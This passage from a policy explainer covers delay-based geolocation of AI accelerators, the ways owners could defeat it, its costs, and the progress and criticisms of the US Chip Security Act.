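away. A signed reply that reaches a landmark in Singapore after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not there. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 1,500 kilometres.

A slow reply is much less informative. If the reply takes 60 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen or across the strait from Singapore on a congested line. Delay also can't reliably show which side of a border a chip is on. Hanoi is only about 300 kilometres from the Chinese city of Nanning, a difference of 3 milliseconds, which ordinary detours in internet cables can easily hide. The proposal therefore calls for a dense network of landmarks near countries with a high risk of diversion.

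The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chip's internal software would cost under $1 million and that the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Across 5 million accelerators, the higher server figure is $2.50 per chip a year. BIS could also check chips without anyone entering the data centre, and far more often than inspectors could visit.

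Avellar and Grunewald list several ways to cheat. An owner can hide a chip's location by routing traffic along a longer path, though the added delay can't make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore. Private fibre lines can make a chip appear closer than it is, presumably because landmarks are calibrated to ordinary internet traffic, which is slower. Calculating distance strictly from the speed of light would remove that advantage, but it would also leave many correctly declared chips with a very wide possible area. Someone could also take over a landmark and falsify the measurement, or extract a chip's key and answer for it from anywhere.

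The method also works only when a chip is running and connected, so it cannot locate servers in transit or in a warehouse. The servers in the Super Micro case were supposedly in storage, and getting no response from them would have been consistent with that claim for a while. After six months, however, getting no response from thousands of expensive servers would have been a strong reason to send an inspector. A lack of response alone cannot prove diversion, because a military user might have legitimate reasons to keep its chips offline.

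Developers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100. Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on its own version, which will use communication delays between the chips and Nvidia's servers. It should appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Avellar and Grunewald still described it as under development in September 2026. In its announcement, Nvidia calls the software "opt-in". It is therefore useful to customers who want to track their own chips or reassure BIS, but a smuggler would not install it unless a seller or a government made it a condition of the sale.

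### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would create such a condition. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The vote came a week after the Super Micro indictment, which gave the bill new urgency, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported.

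The Chip Security Act is not yet law. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported a plan to include it in an amendment to the Senate's version. On 18 November, Rehman wrote in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that negotiations were continuing and that the final text was expected in December.

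The committee's version of the bill is looser than the chip-tracking requirement people often describe. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification, as far as practicable, of whether somebody had illegally diverted the chip. Commerce would choose the method. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists periodic on-site audits, periodic certification by American companies that keep control of their chips, signal-delay checks, and other mechanisms the Secretary approves. Rehman points out that any one of them would be enough.

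Commerce could therefore comply with the law by ordering more inspections of the kind the dummy servers allegedly defeated. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects to the word "periodic", because an owner who knows the date can prepare for it. This objection is sound, and amounts to the formula's condition about random choice. But the quoted wording allows Commerce to make the visits unannounced and test the chips with attestation.

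The industry's main objection is feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. The H100 prototype supports Foster on the basic technique, but it is weaker evidence that the technique would work on millions of chips whose owners may be trying to defeat it.

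Supporters can point to the scale of the smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If servers cost $300,000 and held eight chips each, all the purchases in the Super Micro case would account for about 67,000 of them. The bill would do little about chips already in China, because the requirement applies when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, and a smuggler is unlikely to report the next transfer.
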